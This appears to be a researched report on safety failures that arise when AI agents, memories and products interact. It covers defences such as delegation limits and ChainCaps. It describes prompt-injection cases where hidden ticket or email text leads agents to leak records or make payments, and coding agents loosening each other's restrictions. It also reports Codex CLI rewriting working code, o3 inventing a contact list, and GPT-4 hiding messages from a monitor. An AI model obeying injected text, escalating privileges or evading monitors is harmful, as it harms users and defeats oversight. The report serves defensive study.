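The 18 failed triples matter because testing every pair would have missed them. Checking pairs was enough for Wang and colleagues' list of forbidden patterns, but it is not guaranteed to be enough for an agent's actual behaviour.

The percentages are much less informative. On AgentDojo, Zhang and colleagues used 60 versions of one request, a refund calculation in a banking environment, with only ten different pairs of updates. The 157 eligible cases are therefore largely repeats, and a single update could account for many of the failures. On Agent-SafetyBench, two of 11 cases failed, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%. Agent Security Bench had the widest range, with 47 tasks across ten occupations, and the lowest failure rate. Zhang and colleagues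 say they weren't trying to estimate how common such failures are in deployed systems.

Many pairs were ineligible, including 443 of the 600 on AgentDojo, because the agent was already unsafe without the updates, or because one update alone made it unsafe or stopped it from doing its task. Ordinary tests could find such problems without combining updates.

All of these updates were also inside one agent, so applying the result to separate products is an inference. As with Wang and colleagues' skills, some failures should be rarer between products, which share less. The remaining failures may be harder to find, since perhaps nobody can see both products' updates. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of Qwen3-32B and may handle some of these combinations better, but So and colleagues' results with newer models suggest that better models won't reliably make up for a missing label.

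### Checking combinations as they occur

Testing every combination after each update soon takes a lot of work, as it does with separate deployments. If an agent has ten versions each of its memory, its prompts and skills, and its tools, adding one more version of the memory creates 100 new combinations to test.

Zhang and colleagues instead keep a map of possible interactions. Each point is one version of a memory, prompt, skill or tool, and a link can join two or more points that may affect an action together, which makes the map a hypergraph. When an update arrives, the software searches only within three steps of the affected part and proposes new links there. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, removes implausible ones.

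While the agent works, a monitor tracks which points are in use for the current decision. Once all the points on a link are in use, a safety checker examines the resulting action before it takes effect and can block it. In the example, a link would join Bob's authorisation to the bank account, so the checker would run just before Bob could get access.

| Method | Failures left: AgentDojo | Agent-SafetyBench | Agent Security Bench | Actions checked | Added seconds per task |
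|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 22 of 157 | 2 of 11 | 19 of 1,243 | None | 0 |
| Retest the whole agent after updates | 6 of 157 | 1 of 11 | 5 of 1,243 | None | 77.1–137.8 |
| Check every action | 1 of 157 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 1,243 | 100% | 80.5–139.5 |
| Check interactions on the map | 2 of 157 | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1,243 | 20.1–33.6% | 19.8–32.5 |

With the map, at most 1.27% of eligible pairs still failed, and using it took roughly a quarter of the time needed to check every action. Retesting the whole agent left 12 of the original 43 failures. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a test reveals only the interactions its own runs trigger, so two updates can both be present throughout a test without ever affecting the same action.

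The monitor can also miss an interaction if the link isn't on the map. When Zhang and colleagues searched only two steps from each update on AgentDojo, four failures remained instead of two. The safety checker used each benchmark's own definition of a violation, but a company would have to write its own. A checker with no rule against steered payments would let B pay.

The method would be even harder to use for A and B. The map needs a record of every relevant update, but different teams or suppliers may manage the two systems, and employees can edit the notes by hand. The monitor also starts afresh with each decision. When B pays in May, the outside email that A read in March is no longer in use, so the monitor could connect the payment to the email only if the note still recorded where its information came from.

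### Text planted in assistants' memories

Some companies already try to influence what other people's AI assistants remember. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts to plant promotional text in the assistants' memory. The attempts came from 31 real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law. The text was often behind a website button that offered an AI summary, and was typically an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

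This fits the same four steps. Someone asks for a summary and gets a good one, then weeks later asks for a recommendation and gets one that favours the company. Testing either task alone could reveal nothing wrong. If another company's purchasing agent used the same memory, the planted text could affect what that company buys without anyone reading the original page.

However, Microsoft counted attempts without measuring how many succeeded. The effects varied by assistant and over time, and in multiple cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Its example of a finance chief who signs a multi-year contract because of a biased recommendation is fictional. The report is good evidence that businesses see value in planting such text, but it doesn't show that anyone lost money.

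Many assistants let users see and delete stored memories, and Microsoft recommends doing so regularly. Users are more likely to spot a bad entry if it looks odd than if it looks like one of their own preferences.

### Coding agents in a shared repository

Software projects are the clearest case of planned sharing because several agents may work on the same repository, which stores a project's code and settings. In January 2026, GitHub introduced a memory that its Copilot agents share, so what the coding agent learns can help the code-review agent (GitHub, 2026). In March, GitHub turned the shared memory on by default for individual subscribers to two paid plans (GitHub, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

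GitHub built in sensible protections. The agents check a memory against the current code before they use it, memories expire after 28 days, and repository owners can delete them. Sharing memories can still weaken review, because a reviewer is most useful when it doesn't make the same mistakes as the author. If the coding agent saves a wrong assumption about the project and the check misses it, the review agent may start from that assumption too.

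Agents from different suppliers can also share instructions. Many projects contain a text file that tells coding agents how to work on them. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) notes that one such file, AGENTS.md, is becoming a common format across tools. It cites a count in which 26.3% of 22,854 popular repositories had agent instructions, and a check of 356 repositories in which 23.0% had instructions that referred to code that no longer existed.

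Such instructions can go out of date even in well-run projects. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) found that an agent instruction file at the software company Supabase listed the old version of the dashboard's interface library for 13 days after the dashboard had moved to a new one. In OpenAI's own Codex repository, a file contained an instruction to update a document for 24 days after that document had ceased to exist. A 28-day expiry rule like GitHub's would not have removed either instruction in time, but a check against the current code might have.

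Xu and Wu then tested what agents do with stale instructions. They built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, each added a feature to every project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

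The likely cause is a safety measure. Developers train models to give instructions priority over text they find while using a tool, which helps protect them from prompt injection. The agent software presents the project file as an instruction and the code as the output of a file-reading tool, so the model gives the outdated file priority over the current code.

Xu and Wu tested one agent at a time, but the same thing could happen between two. One agent could correctly move a project to a new convention but leave the instruction file unchanged because nobody asked it to update the file. Another could later follow the file and undo the work, even though both agents had followed their instructions.

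Settings files create a more direct risk. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) describes a finding by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that coding agents on the same computer could be led to loosen each other's restrictions, even if none could change its own. A supplier that tests its agent alone would find only that the agent cannot change its own settings. To prevent this risk, each supplier has to protect its settings from every other program that the agents can control, or the computer's owner has to keep the agents apart.

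Xu and Wu found a much simpler remedy for stale instructions. They added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report the conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex CLI stopped rewriting existing code. But all their projects had an outdated file and correct code. If a security team had just updated the file to ban an unsafe practice still common in the code, the same sentence could lead agents to continue that practice.

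## Agents that call other agents

So far, A and B have been connected only through the notes. Suppose the company now lets B call A whenever it needs something from the mailbox. B is about to pay a €4,800 invoice and asks A for the supplier's current bank details. A finds the fraudster's email and returns the new account number, and B sends the payment to that account.

A call like this consists of a request, the authority behind it, the answer, and what the caller does with the answer. The company can miss the fraud even if it checks all four.

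| Part of the call | What happens | Local check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | B asks A for the supplier's bank details | May B call A? | Yes |
| Authority | A searches the mailbox with its own access | May A read the mailbox? | Yes |
| Answer | A returns the account number from the latest email | Does the answer match the email? | Yes |
| Action | B pays €4,800 into that account | May B pay, and is the amount within its limit? | Yes |

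Suppose agent A reads outside mail and calls agent B with an account number. B's reviewer approved B as a system with no contact with outside mail, but A's call creates that contact, and no check verifies who supplied the account number.

Problems can arise in the request one agent sends another, as well as in the answer it gets back. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user lets a coordinating agent summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text that asks for a payment. The coordinating agent passes this request to a finance agent, but leaves out the read-only restriction on the task. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify the caller, but it can't detect that the request came from an email or that the user had only allowed reading.

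Delegated authority is permission that one agent or person passes to another to act for them. In this case the user delegated permission to read, and two calls later an agent used the authority to pay.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that acts for someone who lacks it. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells what Hardy called a nearly true story about the computing company Tymshare. Tymshare's customers used a compiler that could write debugging output to any file they named. The compiler also collected statistics, so staff gave it permission to write files in its home directory, where the company kept its billing records. A customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

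This fits the four-configuration test. Without the new permission, the operating system would have stopped the compiler from overwriting the billing file, and the permission would have been harmless if the compiler had not let users name an output file. Hardy points out that the code was correct when written and became wrong when staff added the permission.

Checking file names would not have been a good fix, because customers sometimes had legitimate reasons to write to other directories and the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one. Hardy blamed the compiler's two sources of authority, its own and the customer's, which it couldn't keep apart. His solution was a token that both identifies a file and permits its use. He called this token a capability, a narrower use of the word than Spera's. The customer would have needed to supply a token for the billing file, which he didn't have.

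*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) states the problem as four conditions: the user lacks a permission, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the permission because of that request. The payment fraud meets all but the third, because the fraudster writes to A and never contacts B. Even if B checked the permissions of everyone who sent it a request, it would never check the fraudster's.

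A single agent can be a confused deputy too. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example in which an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent uses its own access to answer. Reid and colleagues describe a two-agent version, in which an agent that lacks a permission asks an agent that has it. They consider language models particularly susceptible because developers generally don't train them to question a user's authority.

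### ServiceNow agents that could enlist each other

ServiceNow sells software that companies use for IT tickets and other internal requests. In November 2025 the security firm AppOmni reported that ServiceNow's AI agents could find and enlist each other under three default settings:

- The default language model supported agent discovery, which lets an agent get help from others.
- Agents on the same chat channel automatically joined the same team.
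- Newly published agents were visible to the rest of their team.

Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents for an administrator. One categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. Costello then used an account with few permissions to file a ticket containing hidden instructions. When the administrator had the first agent process this ticket, it called the second, which copied a confidential ticket into Costello's ticket, where his account could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The agents had the administrator's permissions because the administrator had started the task.

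ServiceNow confirmed that this behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding was alarming because it wasn't a bug. ServiceNow's response leaves customers to deal with the problem, and they may approve two agents separately without realising that publishing both to the same channel connects them. They can put the agents on separate teams or require a person to confirm each change to a record.

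AppOmni, which demonstrated this attack, launched a monitoring product for ServiceNow agents in the same month, and it describes no attack on a real customer. It also reports no results for either agent alone. If the administrator had asked the second agent to read the ticket, that agent might have followed the hidden instructions by itself, and the harm would then not be a strict interaction hazard.

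### Passing on less authority

An agent that calls another can limit the authority it passes on to what the sub-task needs. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) found no built-in limits on delegated authority in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen, which are common tools for building agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, ties each credential to one server but doesn't narrow authority from one agent to the next. Dantuluri and Sundi tested only LangGraph, and for the others they inspected code or read the specification. Their company also sells a product that addresses the gap. The finding is still plausible, because none of these tools is presented as an authorisation system.

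They also built a program that issues a narrower credential at each call. In a simulation with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could perform all of them with an ordinary shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with the narrower ones. This result mostly follows from the design, since the program allows exactly what the caller delegated.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) sets out detailed rules for how agents delegate authority. Each grant of authority specifies a holder, a purpose, the kinds of data and operations it covers, the permitted destinations, and how many more times agents can pass it on. An agent can pass on less authority than it has but never more, and cancelling a grant also cancels every grant derived from it. Software outside the language model enforces these rules. For example, an agent that formats a contract summary can send text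 only to the user, so a hidden instruction to send clauses to an outside address fails.

In tests with injected instructions, two open models attempted what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of 45 cases respectively, and the software blocked every attempt. In a separate study of longer conversations, the software cut leakage from 84.4% to 20%.

Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that if a control ignores the content and amount of data, it cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. For instance, an agent that is allowed to comment on a public code repository can put a secret in a comment.

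Narrower authority would not reliably stop the payment fraud either. Even if B were authorised to pay only one €4,800 invoice, it could still pay the fraudster unless the authorisation also specified the account. The false account number is data, so a control has to track where data came from and what agents may use it for.

### ChainCaps

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives every piece of data a list of places it may go. When an agent combines data, the result may go only where all the lists allow. The software sits between an agent and its tools, so neither has to change.

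Suppose an agent prepares a report on pay. It reads a confidential salary file and a public web page with industry figures, then uses a tool to summarise both.

| | Show to the user | Save in the personnel folder | Email to an outside address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary file | Yes | Yes | No |
| Web page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Most that the summary tool allows | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resulting summary | Yes | Yes | No |

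The agent can show the summary to the user, but the software blocks it from emailing the summary to an outside address. Checking each tool separately would have allowed the email, because the agent has permission to read the file, summarise text and send email.

In symbols, if tool t turns inputs x₁ to xₖ into output y, then

B(y) = P(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

where B is the list for a piece of data and P(t) is the most that the tool allows for its output. An intersection can remove destinations but never add one. If the software lets data go somewhere, every source behind that data must therefore have allowed that destination from the start. Translating the summary or sending it through ten more tools doesn't change this. In Spera's model, combining capabilities can only make more things possible, while here combining data can only make fewer possible. The one way to add a destination is an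 explicit exception, a signed token that works once for one specific action.

The software can't determine which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so it treats all of them as influences. Once the agent has read the salary file, the software blocks it from emailing an outsider, even about lunch. The software wrongly blocked 45% of difficult legitimate tasks. Starting afresh between tasks reduced this to 20%.

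Jiang and colleagues ran five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 legitimate ones, three times each with and without the defence.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without ChainCaps | With ChainCaps | Legitimate tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
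| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

The tasks concentrate on this kind of failure by design, so the failure rates without the defence don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

The ChainCaps paper also replayed recorded runs through simplified versions of two earlier defences. ChainCaps blocked 24.4% to 63.1% of the runs, depending on the model, while the better of the other two blocked 7.7% to 24.4%. The ChainCaps figures are lower than the results in the table, probably because they include runs in which the model never attempted the attack. The evidence for this is that they all match whole numbers out of 168, the number of attack runs per model.

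The defence depends on accurate descriptions of what each tool reads and where it can send data. In a separate test, it blocked every attack when experts wrote the descriptions, and 90.9% when the descriptions were based on a checklist. With naive descriptions, it blocked only 27.3%, and half of the legitimate tasks also failed. These percentages fit 10 and 3 out of 11 attacks, so the test may have been small. A dishonest supplier could also write a false description.

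ChainCaps also depends on tracking data as it moves. Most of the remaining successful attacks used steps that it could track only partly, such as an agent writing a script that ran later.

All these tests involved single agents with tools. ChainCaps would treat a called agent as one more tool, and couldn't track that agent's own calls unless they also passed through ChainCaps. In the payment fraud, the company could give outside mail a list that excludes payments, though a real change of bank details would then need an exception. But if A saved the details in the notes and B read them under a separate installation, the details would probably get the list for the notes file instead of the one for outside mail.

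### Errors that build up without an attacker

If five agents are each right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right with probability 0.98⁵, or about 90%. With 20 agents, this falls to 67%.

If five agents each err in 2% of runs, at least one errs in at most 5 × 2% = 10% of runs, however their errors are related. If their errors are independent, the figure is about 9.6%, close to that maximum. If they always err in the same runs, which is more likely when they share a model, it is 2%. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the general formula for independent errors, 1 − (1 − V)^d for d agents with error rate V, as a rough upper bound on failures, partly because later agents can correct earlier ones.

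They can also make errors worse. If a reviewer measured the 98% on correct inputs, it doesn't show what the agent does with wrong ones. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how individual agents respond to errors and used this to predict how errors spread through a system. Across three Qwen models and six ways of organising the agents, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with what happened, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. A reviewer could therefore learn something about a future chain by giving one agent slightly wrong inputs and recording whether it corrects them, asks about them or passes them on.

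Small losses of information can add up quickly. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. At first the model could answer about 96% of factual questions about the articles from the text. By the eighth rewrite it could answer fewer than 60%, so each rewrite lost, on average, roughly 6% of the answers that were still correct. A reviewer who looked at only one rewrite might well have found it acceptable. GPT-3.5 is very old by late 2026, so the rate itself is out of date.

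Reid and colleagues cite a test in which a planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. More steps can also hurt a single agent's performance. *Less Is More* (2026) studied chatbots that answer questions about program code. With one model, a multi-step agent got 25.0% of answers right, compared with 58.3% for a simpler design, and solved nothing that the simpler design missed. Accumulating errors would explain this, but the study didn't isolate them as the cause.

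An accurate message can also cause problems if it is incomplete. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot correctly passes the request to a booking agent. Neither message gives the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office, as most are, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. A form with a required field for the departure airport would have made the agent stop and ask.

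They also describe a real case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created a suitably named empty file, and other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, each for more than eight hours, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Using models from different companies did not prevent the error from spreading.

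### Agents with different owners

A company that runs the whole chain can require forms, keep logs and test all the agents together. When the agents belong to different organisations, each side usually sees only its own half. Reid and colleagues warn that even a shared form may not be enough, because two companies can understand a field such as "deadline" differently. One might mean the day goods leave the warehouse and the other the day they arrive. Both agents would fill in the form correctly, and the order would still be late. Reid and colleagues recommend agreed definitions and joint tests. They argue mainly from how organisations differ and offer little measurement of how often this kind of failure happens.

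Agents with different owners may have different goals. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure based on the agents' goals and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

| Failure | Meaning | Experiments and real events | Mostly argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal act in incompatible ways | Simulated drivers trained on different countries' rules blocked emergency vehicles | Failures when agents have no time to communicate |
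| Conflict | Agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none | Models used up shared resources and escalated military conflicts in simulations | Agents that threaten or extort each other |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate at others' expense when they should not | Petrol stations' margins rose after they adopted pricing algorithms; GPT-4 sent hidden messages in a test | Agents that jointly defeat safety checks meant to keep them apart |

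The driving experiment is the closest to an interaction hazard. The researchers trained one model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each rule works if everyone follows it. But the researchers deliberately trained the models to clash, so the result shows that such failures are possible, not how common they are.

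The evidence on conflict comes from simulations. In one test, even the most advanced models kept a shared resource, such as a fish stock, from collapsing only 54% of the time. Reid and colleagues note that the models had neutral instructions, and that an agent may overlook sustainability unless its owner asks for it.

There is evidence of collusion from a real market. Profit margins at German petrol stations rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms. Hammond and colleagues report a rise of 28% in markets with two competitors, while Reid and colleagues cite the same research for about 36% in markets with two or three. These algorithms weren't language models. GPT-4, a language model, got hidden messages past a monitor 26% of the time, but the researchers had told it to hide them.

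The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (February 2025), which summarizes work by Hammond and colleagues, acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) adds that a list of failures can't show which conditions are enough to cause one. It proposes changing one rule of interaction at a time, such as who can see whose output or who acts first, to find out when a failure appears and what prevents it.

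## One product's output in another product's search results

Someone has to set up a call between two agents, but a web page can connect products whose owners have never dealt with each other. Suppose a chatbot wrongly answers that a water company has raised its prices by 20%:

1. The user repeats the figure in a blog post.
2. A search engine adds the post to its index.
3. A different product, an AI search tool, retrieves the post and gives someone else the figure, with the post as its source.
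4. That person publishes the figure too, so the next search finds two pages that agree.

The pages look like independent confirmation, but both come from the same chatbot mistake. That mistake is an ordinary defect, but the false confirmation arises only when both products are running, and nobody involved can see the whole loop.

| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's operator | The question and the wrong answer | That the user published it |
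| Blog's owner | The post | Which products retrieve it |
| Search tool's operator | The post and the tool's own answer | The chatbot conversation behind the post |
| Reader | The answer and its list of sources | That conversation, or pages the tool retrieved but didn't cite |

*Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) points out that AI search tools produce their list of sources together with the answer, so the list doesn't show which other pages the tools processed.

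Neither operator's accuracy test covers the loop. The chatbot's operator can measure how often answers are wrong, but this test ends before anyone publishes them. The search tool's operator can compare each claim with the pages cited for it. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, did this for 98,020 claims from the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. The cited pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and didn't address another 7.0%. The false water price would have counted as supported, like the remaining 89%, because the blog post supports it. A search tool can also raise its score on this test by repeating false pages more accurately.

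### Bard and Bing in March 2023

In March 2023 a user asked Google's new chatbot Bard when Google would shut it down. Bard answered that Google already had, based on a joke in a forum comment. Windows Central's *Google Bard says it's 'already shut down' in obvious mistake* (2023) correctly reported this as an error. By the morning of 22 March, Microsoft's Bing chatbot was also stating that Google had shut Bard down, citing that article. Windows Central's *Google Bard and Bing Chat made it look like I shared fake news* recounts that the article's writer had thought the headline was clear.

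The Verge's *Google and Microsoft's chatbots are already citing one another* (2023) described the steps by which the joke reached Bing. Bing's answer was correct again before the reporter finished writing.

Each chatbot misread its source, so this isn't strictly an interaction hazard. Comparing Bing's answer with the cited article would have exposed the error, but the same check would not catch the false water price. Still, the case shows that even an accurate correction can feed a loop. Journalists were also watching this claim closely, and few errors get that much attention.

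### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, in October 2025. It had 885,279 articles within a day, according to Fortune (2025). In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected nearly all of them and found 1,050 citations of shared conversations between people and xAI's own chatbot, Grok.

In one of these, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. Grok described some of the material in its answer as speculative, but the first section of Verhofstadt's Grokipedia article includes a claim from that answer and cites the conversation as its source. Such citations are rare, at very roughly one in 40,000.

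heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that The Guardian found Grokipedia's content in answers from ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, and that the content has also appeared in answers from Claude. These reports document each step from a Grok answer to another company's chatbot, but they don't trace any one claim through every step.

Copying can also make one source look like two. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 56% of Grokipedia's articles carry a notice that they are adapted from Wikipedia, but that some others copy it without a notice. For example, both encyclopedias' articles on an Indian power station contain the faulty phrase "Commissioned on 1996". A search tool that retrieved both would get two encyclopedia articles that agree. Only about one in 100,000 of Grokipedia's references leads to Wikipedia or its sister sites, so the references would rarely reveal the connection.

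*Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared 200 Grokipedia articles on core topics with their Wikipedia counterparts. The Grokipedia articles cited fewer sources per 1,000 words, which gives readers less to check, and smaller shares of those sources were academic or news sources.

### How often AI search tools cite AI-written pages

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They could read 19,154 of the 26,266 pages cited, and the detector Pangram classified about 16% of those as AI-written. The share was highest among Copilot's citations (27.8%), followed by Gemini's (14.7%), Perplexity's (9.4%) and ChatGPT's (7.3%).

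The detector made no errors on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts that the researchers had generated, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same share of the AI-written pages among those cited, the true share of AI-written pages would be about 23% (0.16 / 0.69) rather than 16%. That correction is too large if people wrote some of the 105 articles. Zero false alarms in 200 human texts is also compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%, which would lower the 23% estimate by nearly two percentage points.

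In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) found a far higher share for ChatGPT. Both work for Graphite, a marketing firm. Most of their questions were requests to compare things like products and restaurants, and marketers particularly want to influence such comparisons.

| | Allaham and Diakopoulos | Druck and Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Politics, health, environment | Mostly comparisons of products, brands and places |
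| Detector | Pangram | GPTZero |
| Counted as AI-written | "Likely" or "highly likely" AI | AI or a mix of AI and human |
| Share of ChatGPT's citations | 7.3% | 38.9% in January 2026; 42.7% in June |

These figures are averages over different questions and use different definitions, so they don't contradict each other. The rise between January and June is more informative, since Druck and Smith used the same questions both times. More AI-written pages are also becoming available to cite. By October 2025, AI was producing about as many new online articles as people were, according to a Graphite analysis reported in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

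None of these figures measures how common loops are. An AI-written page can be accurate, and a person can repeat a chatbot's mistake in their own words. To identify a loop, researchers would have to trace a published claim back to an earlier answer, which would often require the chatbot operator's records.

There is better evidence that new pages quickly reach AI search tools. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, published ordinary posts about a concept they had made up, and eight of ten AI search platforms cited their content within seven days. The concept had not appeared online before, so the posts must have been the source, but the test was also easier than usual because no accurate pages competed with them. A public page can affect anyone who asks about its topic, while text planted in one assistant's memory affects only those who use that memory.

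### A simple model of the loop

The following model is an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose each false page leads on average to R further false pages. The first page leads to R pages, those lead to R² more, and so on. For R below 1, the expected total, including the first page, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The expected total is 5 pages if R is 0.8, 10 if R is 0.9, and 20 if R is 0.95. If R is 1 or more, the expected total grows without limit.

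R can be split into three parts:

R = answers given on the topic × share that repeat the false page × new pages per repeated answer

Suppose AI search tools answer 1,000 questions on the topic while the page is online. If 4% of the answers repeat the false claim and people publish 2% of those, R is 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.8.

In this model, two products can each look safe alone and be unsafe together. Suppose each false page leads to an average of 0.6 more false pages through one search tool and 0.6 through another. With either tool alone, the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 pages. With both, each false page leads to an average of 1.2 more (R = 1.2), and the expected total grows without limit. Each operator could correctly report that errors die out when its own product is the only one running.

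A few spot checks could easily miss this. If the number of further false pages each one leads to follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, 45% of false pages lead to no others when R is 0.8. Even when R is 1.2, about 69% of chains eventually die out.

Real growth would also have limits. Pages on one topic compete for the same answers, so R falls as more answers already repeat the claim. But R can rise early on if a tool gives a claim more weight when several pages make it. In the example, R reaches 1 if the share of answers that repeat the claim rises from 4% to 5%.

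*Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) models in more detail how good and bad answers on a new topic move between the web, a search engine and a chatbot. With moderate chatbot use, the web ended up with a smaller share of bad answers than with no chatbots. In a future scenario, people rely mainly on the chatbot and check its answers less. A bad answer is 73% as likely as the best one to pass their check, up from 33%, and the share of bad answers is about ten times as high. The team chose these settings, so the result illustrates the risk of less checking and is not a forecast.

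### Design choices that lower R

Search tool operators can lower R in several ways. Apart from the detector's 31% miss rate, the effects in this table are assumptions.

| Design choice | Assumed effect | R | Expected pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 0.8 | 5 |
| Label claims that rest on one AI-written page | People publish 1% of repeated answers instead of 2% | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Exclude pages that a detector flags | 31% of false pages get through | 0.25 | 1.3 |
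| Count copies as one source and require two origins | 0.5% of answers repeat the claim instead of 4% | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Labels work only if the tool can identify what to label. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 pages that their detector had flagged, and none disclosed the use of AI.

Excluding flagged pages would also remove accurate ones. Pew Research Center notes that detectors sometimes mistake human writing for AI writing and the reverse, so they are better suited to estimating the share of pages written by AI than to judging a single page. They are also little help when someone asks a chatbot for a list of the best films and then writes the article themselves, even though, as Druck and Smith point out, the article's content still comes from the chatbot.

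Counting sources by origin addresses the false confirmation. A tool could recognise the copied power station article from its wording, but a paraphrase would be much harder to match. Requiring two origins would also hold back true reports that only one journalist has published so far.

Better ranking can help too. In experiments at the search company Naver for *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) added deliberately harmful pages to the material being searched. A standard keyword method let through about 19% of the harmful content, while rankers that used language models suppressed more of it. Better ranking is less useful against an honest mistake on an otherwise good page.

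An operator can also let the tool decline to answer when little information exists on a new topic. In Garetto and colleagues' model, this made bad answers less likely to outnumber good ones early on, but it also left more questions unanswered.

### When a model retrieves its own pages

Druck and Smith also simulated the loop with real language models. In their most realistic version, a model answered a question ten times using pages returned by a search. They then had a model turn one of the answers into an article, added the article to the searchable pages, and repeated the process for up to 30 rounds. They called the answers collapsed when all ten named the same items or, for more general questions, when all the answers they compared said essentially the same thing.

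Across all versions, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. In the largest group with the realistic design, which had 742 comparison questions, the share that had collapsed rose from 7% in the first round to 74% in the last. In a simpler version, the researchers asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch. After five rounds, one streamer had gone from half of the answers to all of them, while another who had often been included had disappeared.

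This seems to happen mainly because models favour their own writing. They cited 38.9% of the articles based on their own answers, compared with 9.4% of the other AI-written pages and 7.4% of the human-written ones. After adjustment for quality, a page based on the model's own answer was still about 26 percentage points more likely to be cited, while AI authorship alone made no difference.

The effect could therefore be weaker between products that use different models. Druck and Smith didn't test this, but they cite a simulation by Wang, Horiguchi and colleagues (2025) in which different models with a shared database became more alike. Druck and Smith's own simulations also added no new human writing, which probably made collapse more likely. Collapse means answers become uniform, not that they become false. Druck and Smith don't claim to have shown that it is already happening on the web.

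Training models on model output is a separate loop because it changes the model itself. Retrieval changes what a model reads for one answer, so deleting a false page can stop its direct effect. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose rare material and eventually produce text unlike the original data, an effect called model collapse. Druck and Smith compare it to rolling a die ten times, getting no twos, and making a new die that can never land on two. Later work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, which Garetto and colleagues summarise, suggests that models avoid this collapse if the original data stays in the training set as generated data accumulates. Keeping the original pages gave much less protection in Druck and Smith's retrieval simulations, perhaps because a search passes only a few passages to the model.

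### Feedback outside web search

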